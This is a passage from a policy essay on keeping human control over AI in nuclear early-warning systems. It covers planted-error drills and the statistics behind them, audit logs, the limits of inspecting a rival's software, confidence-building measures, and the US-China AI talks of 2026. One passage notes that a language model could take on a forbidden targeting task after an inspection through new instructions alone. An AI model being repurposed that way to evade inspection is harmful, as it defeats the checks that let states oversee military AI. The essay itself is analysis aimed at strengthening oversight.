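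Testers can also check whether independent confirmation works in the time available. They could feed a false missile track into a copy of the merging software and measure how long an officer with a separate radar display takes to contradict it. If the officer takes nine minutes and the leader has seven, the second source will come too late to help. Switching off the AI for a practice shift would show whether the crew can assess a warning without it.

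Records would let an inquiry reconstruct what happened. They should include the version of the software, the data it received, what it displayed and what it filtered out. They should also show which data the officer opened and for how long, and what the officer decided and why. An investigator could then distinguish an officer who compared the satellite and radar readings from one who clicked "approve" after two seconds.

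This evidence has limits too. An officer who knows that auditors measure viewing time can leave the radar window open and look elsewhere. Anyone who stole the records would learn which false signals had fooled the crew. If an officer has agreed with the software 4,000 times in a row, auditors cannot tell from the log whether the officer checked it each time or stopped checking years ago, because the software may have been right every time. To find out, someone has to make the software give wrong answers deliberately.

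### Drills with planted errors

In such a drill, testers slip false outputs in among ordinary ones and count how many the crew misses. If a crew misses a share *p* of all errors, its chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the crew misses fewer than 5 per cent, the testers need enough errors that a crew with a 5 per cent miss rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score:

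0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.051, but 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

The crew therefore has to catch all 59 planted errors. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1 per cent, it has to catch all 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. If it misses any, the test needs more planted errors to support the same claim.

| Errors the crew missed | Planted errors needed to claim fewer than 5% missed | Planted errors needed to claim fewer than 1% missed |
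|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The testers must choose a row before they begin. If they extended the drill after each miss until the numbers looked acceptable, they could no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

At one planted error a month, a crew would need almost five years to face 59 errors and 25 years to face 299. By then the software would have changed and most of the officers would have left. The earlier illustration of Saltini and Pan's method assumed that officers miss one false warning in 100. That is not an especially demanding standard, but a government would need 299 perfect results just to support that assumption.

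Pooling results across crews is faster but can hide a weak crew. If 20 crews each faced 15 errors, the command would have 300 results, but a crew that missed 10 per cent of errors would still have about a one in five chance of catching all 15.

A failed test can also mislead, because a crew that misses only 1 per cent of errors still has about a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one in a test of 59.

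The drill must also include convincing simulated attacks that the software reports correctly. Otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by rejecting every warning. To claim that officers wrongly reject fewer than 5 per cent of true warnings, the testers would need at least 59 more cases, and the crew would have to accept the warning in every one.

Drills probably overstate how vigilant officers are, partly because planted errors are more common than real ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Officers who expect a planted error every week may catch errors they would miss after ten uneventful years.

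Testers can also plant only errors they can imagine, so a crew that has learned to spot copied radar tracks may have no defence against a fault nobody has seen. And officers know that a mistake in a simulator will not kill anyone.

Airports test screeners during real work by projecting images of weapons onto the live X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who reports a weapon learns at once whether it was a test image, and if it wasn't, someone opens the bag. Nobody should do the same with a live missile-warning display, because the 1979 false alarm began in roughly that way. A separate simulator is safer, but the crew would know that no attack is real.

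A poor drill result is therefore more informative than a good one. A crew that misses many errors when it expects them will probably do no better on a routine shift, whereas catching all 299 shows only how well a crew performs during a test.

### Why a rival cannot simply inspect the software

Rivals would have little reason to believe a government that said it had done all this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. But as Lin argues, countries could not easily verify what a rival's software does.

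To check software, inspectors would have to establish which program runs on the rival's computers, how it responds to untested data, and whether anyone will alter it after they leave. A digital fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file, can help with the first task. Changing the file changes the code, so matching fingerprints show that two copies are identical. But the inspectors must trust the computer that calculates the fingerprint, and they cannot learn from it how the program behaves.

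Inspectors could not treat every later software change as cheating, because armed forces have to repair security flaws. A language model might not need any new code to take on a forbidden task. An operator could have it draft maintenance schedules during the inspection and rank nuclear targets the next day, just by giving it different instructions.

Inspectors with full access would also learn how their government could deceive the warning system or break into it. An inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival could leave the inspected country less safe, so states are more likely to accept measures that do not expose their code.

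### What states could offer each other

The table compares five such measures. Its entries on cheating are judgements, because states have little experience of applying any of them to AI.

| Measure | Cost to the state | Chance of cheating | Objection from those who would have to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of human control | Almost none | High, because a false declaration looks like a true one | Others may use it to judge later conduct |
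| Exchange of doctrine | Officials' time and some secrecy | High for whatever a state leaves out | A weaker state may reveal how to paralyse its command |
| Agreed list of forbidden functions | Lost uses of AI and long negotiations | High, because the functions are in software | A rival that cheats may respond faster |
| Firebreak | New equipment, testing and some delay | High in software; lower for a physical gap that inspectors may visit | The barrier could hold up a valid order |
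| More time for leaders | Giving up some options for a fast response; perhaps new forces that can survive an attack | Lower for visible changes to weapons, high for secret war plans | An enemy might destroy missiles on the ground |

Declarations are so easy to make that most nuclear-armed states have already made one. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to go further and formally commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A treaty would increase the political damage to a state caught breaking it, but it would not make violations easier to detect. Its main effect might be domestic, since officers and legislators could cite it to oppose a system their own government wanted to buy.

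Exchanging doctrine could at least show whether two governments mean the same thing by the same terms. Su and colleagues report that in China, "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers primarily to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American definition is much broader. The two countries could therefore sign the same statement about human control of NC3 and apply it to different equipment. Diplomats could discover this difference without revealing how any system works, though neither side could be sure the other had described its doctrine honestly.

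An agreed list of forbidden functions would make such misunderstandings less likely. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states could identify the attributes of AI systems that they find destabilising. A list might prohibit software from raising the readiness of nuclear forces by itself, or from passing on launch authority when it loses contact with the leadership. Russia would have reason to object to the second ban because its Perimeter system reportedly does something similar. It would have to describe the system, change it or give it up, while relying on US assurances that no American program did the same.

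Kimball also proposes technical talks on his automated firebreaks, which would have to recognise the actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Klare and Liang give the example of a conventional strike on a site that the enemy also uses for nuclear command. A firebreak could stop that strike only if its designers had listed the site, and the enemy is unlikely to disclose it. A state could use its own intelligence to make the list, but the list would leave out any sites its intelligence services had not identified.

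A physical firebreak, such as the one Klare and Liang proposed between warning and launch systems, would be easier to check than software, which can contain hidden functions. Inspectors would still have to rule out every cable and radio link between the two systems. Commanders would object that any extra step might stop a president's valid order from getting through.

Giving leaders more time to decide would help, regardless of what software a rival uses. Kimball wants states to take concrete steps away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. If a president planned to respond only after warheads had exploded, a nine-minute radar check would no longer come too late. Officers would also have less reason to accept the software's rating without looking at the data.

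Some of these changes are visible. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, inspectors could visit bases and check how many warheads a missile carried. Similar inspections might confirm that crews had removed warheads from missiles and stored them elsewhere, but they could not confirm that a president had abandoned a secret plan to launch on warning of an attack. New START inspections stopped in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

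One serious objection is that a country with missiles in known silos could lose them in an attack if it waited to launch. Another is that if both sides had taken their missiles off alert, each might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis for fear that the other would finish first. Submarines reduce both problems but are expensive, and smaller nuclear powers may have few or none.

States may also be moving in the other direction. Su and colleagues warn that fear of falling behind in AI could push a nuclear-armed state towards launching on warning. Even so, this measure would do the most for human control because its benefit does not depend on trusting a rival's code, though it would also require the largest concessions from states.

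### Where the talks stand

In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal called the Rome Declaration. According to Kimball, it urges governments to act now, with help from AI developers, researchers and the international community, to avoid the reckless integration of AI into nuclear operations. The appeal does not bind any government, but developers can act on part of it without government involvement by sharing methods for finding errors in their models.

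The most active official talks are between the United States and China. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their economic and trade consultations. At the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

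The value of the incident channel depends on when a government has to use it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be responsible for the channel on each side. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to report to each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

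Those examples mostly concern AI agents that break into computers or attackers who use AI, rather than false missile warnings. If American software mistook debris for Chinese missiles and American bombers went on alert, quickly sending a message could keep Beijing from seeing the alert as preparation for an attack. But Washington would have to admit that its warning system had failed, and Beijing might suspect that the explanation was a trick. Beijing would have less reason for suspicion if the two governments had already agreed that such an alert requires a message.

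On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Test methods for commercial models would also be useful for nuclear software if the armed forces adopted them.

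When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

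The agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI covers conventional operations as well as nuclear ones, so it is broader than the Biden-Xi affirmation of 2024. It is also weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. VOA notes that none of the written statements after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

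Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the AI dialogue in November or the presidents' meeting took its place. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

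President Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint declaration promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing arsenals because its own is much smaller. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeated that such negotiations were neither fair nor realistic at this stage. That objection applies less to talks about false warnings, which threaten all three countries whatever the size of their arsenals.

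Britain and France, the other two nuclear-weapon states under the NPT, were not at the summit. The Arms Control Association reported on 1 November that the nuclear-weapon states had been consulting one another, but it is unclear whether they discussed AI. As a modest first step, the five could compare their definitions of NC3.
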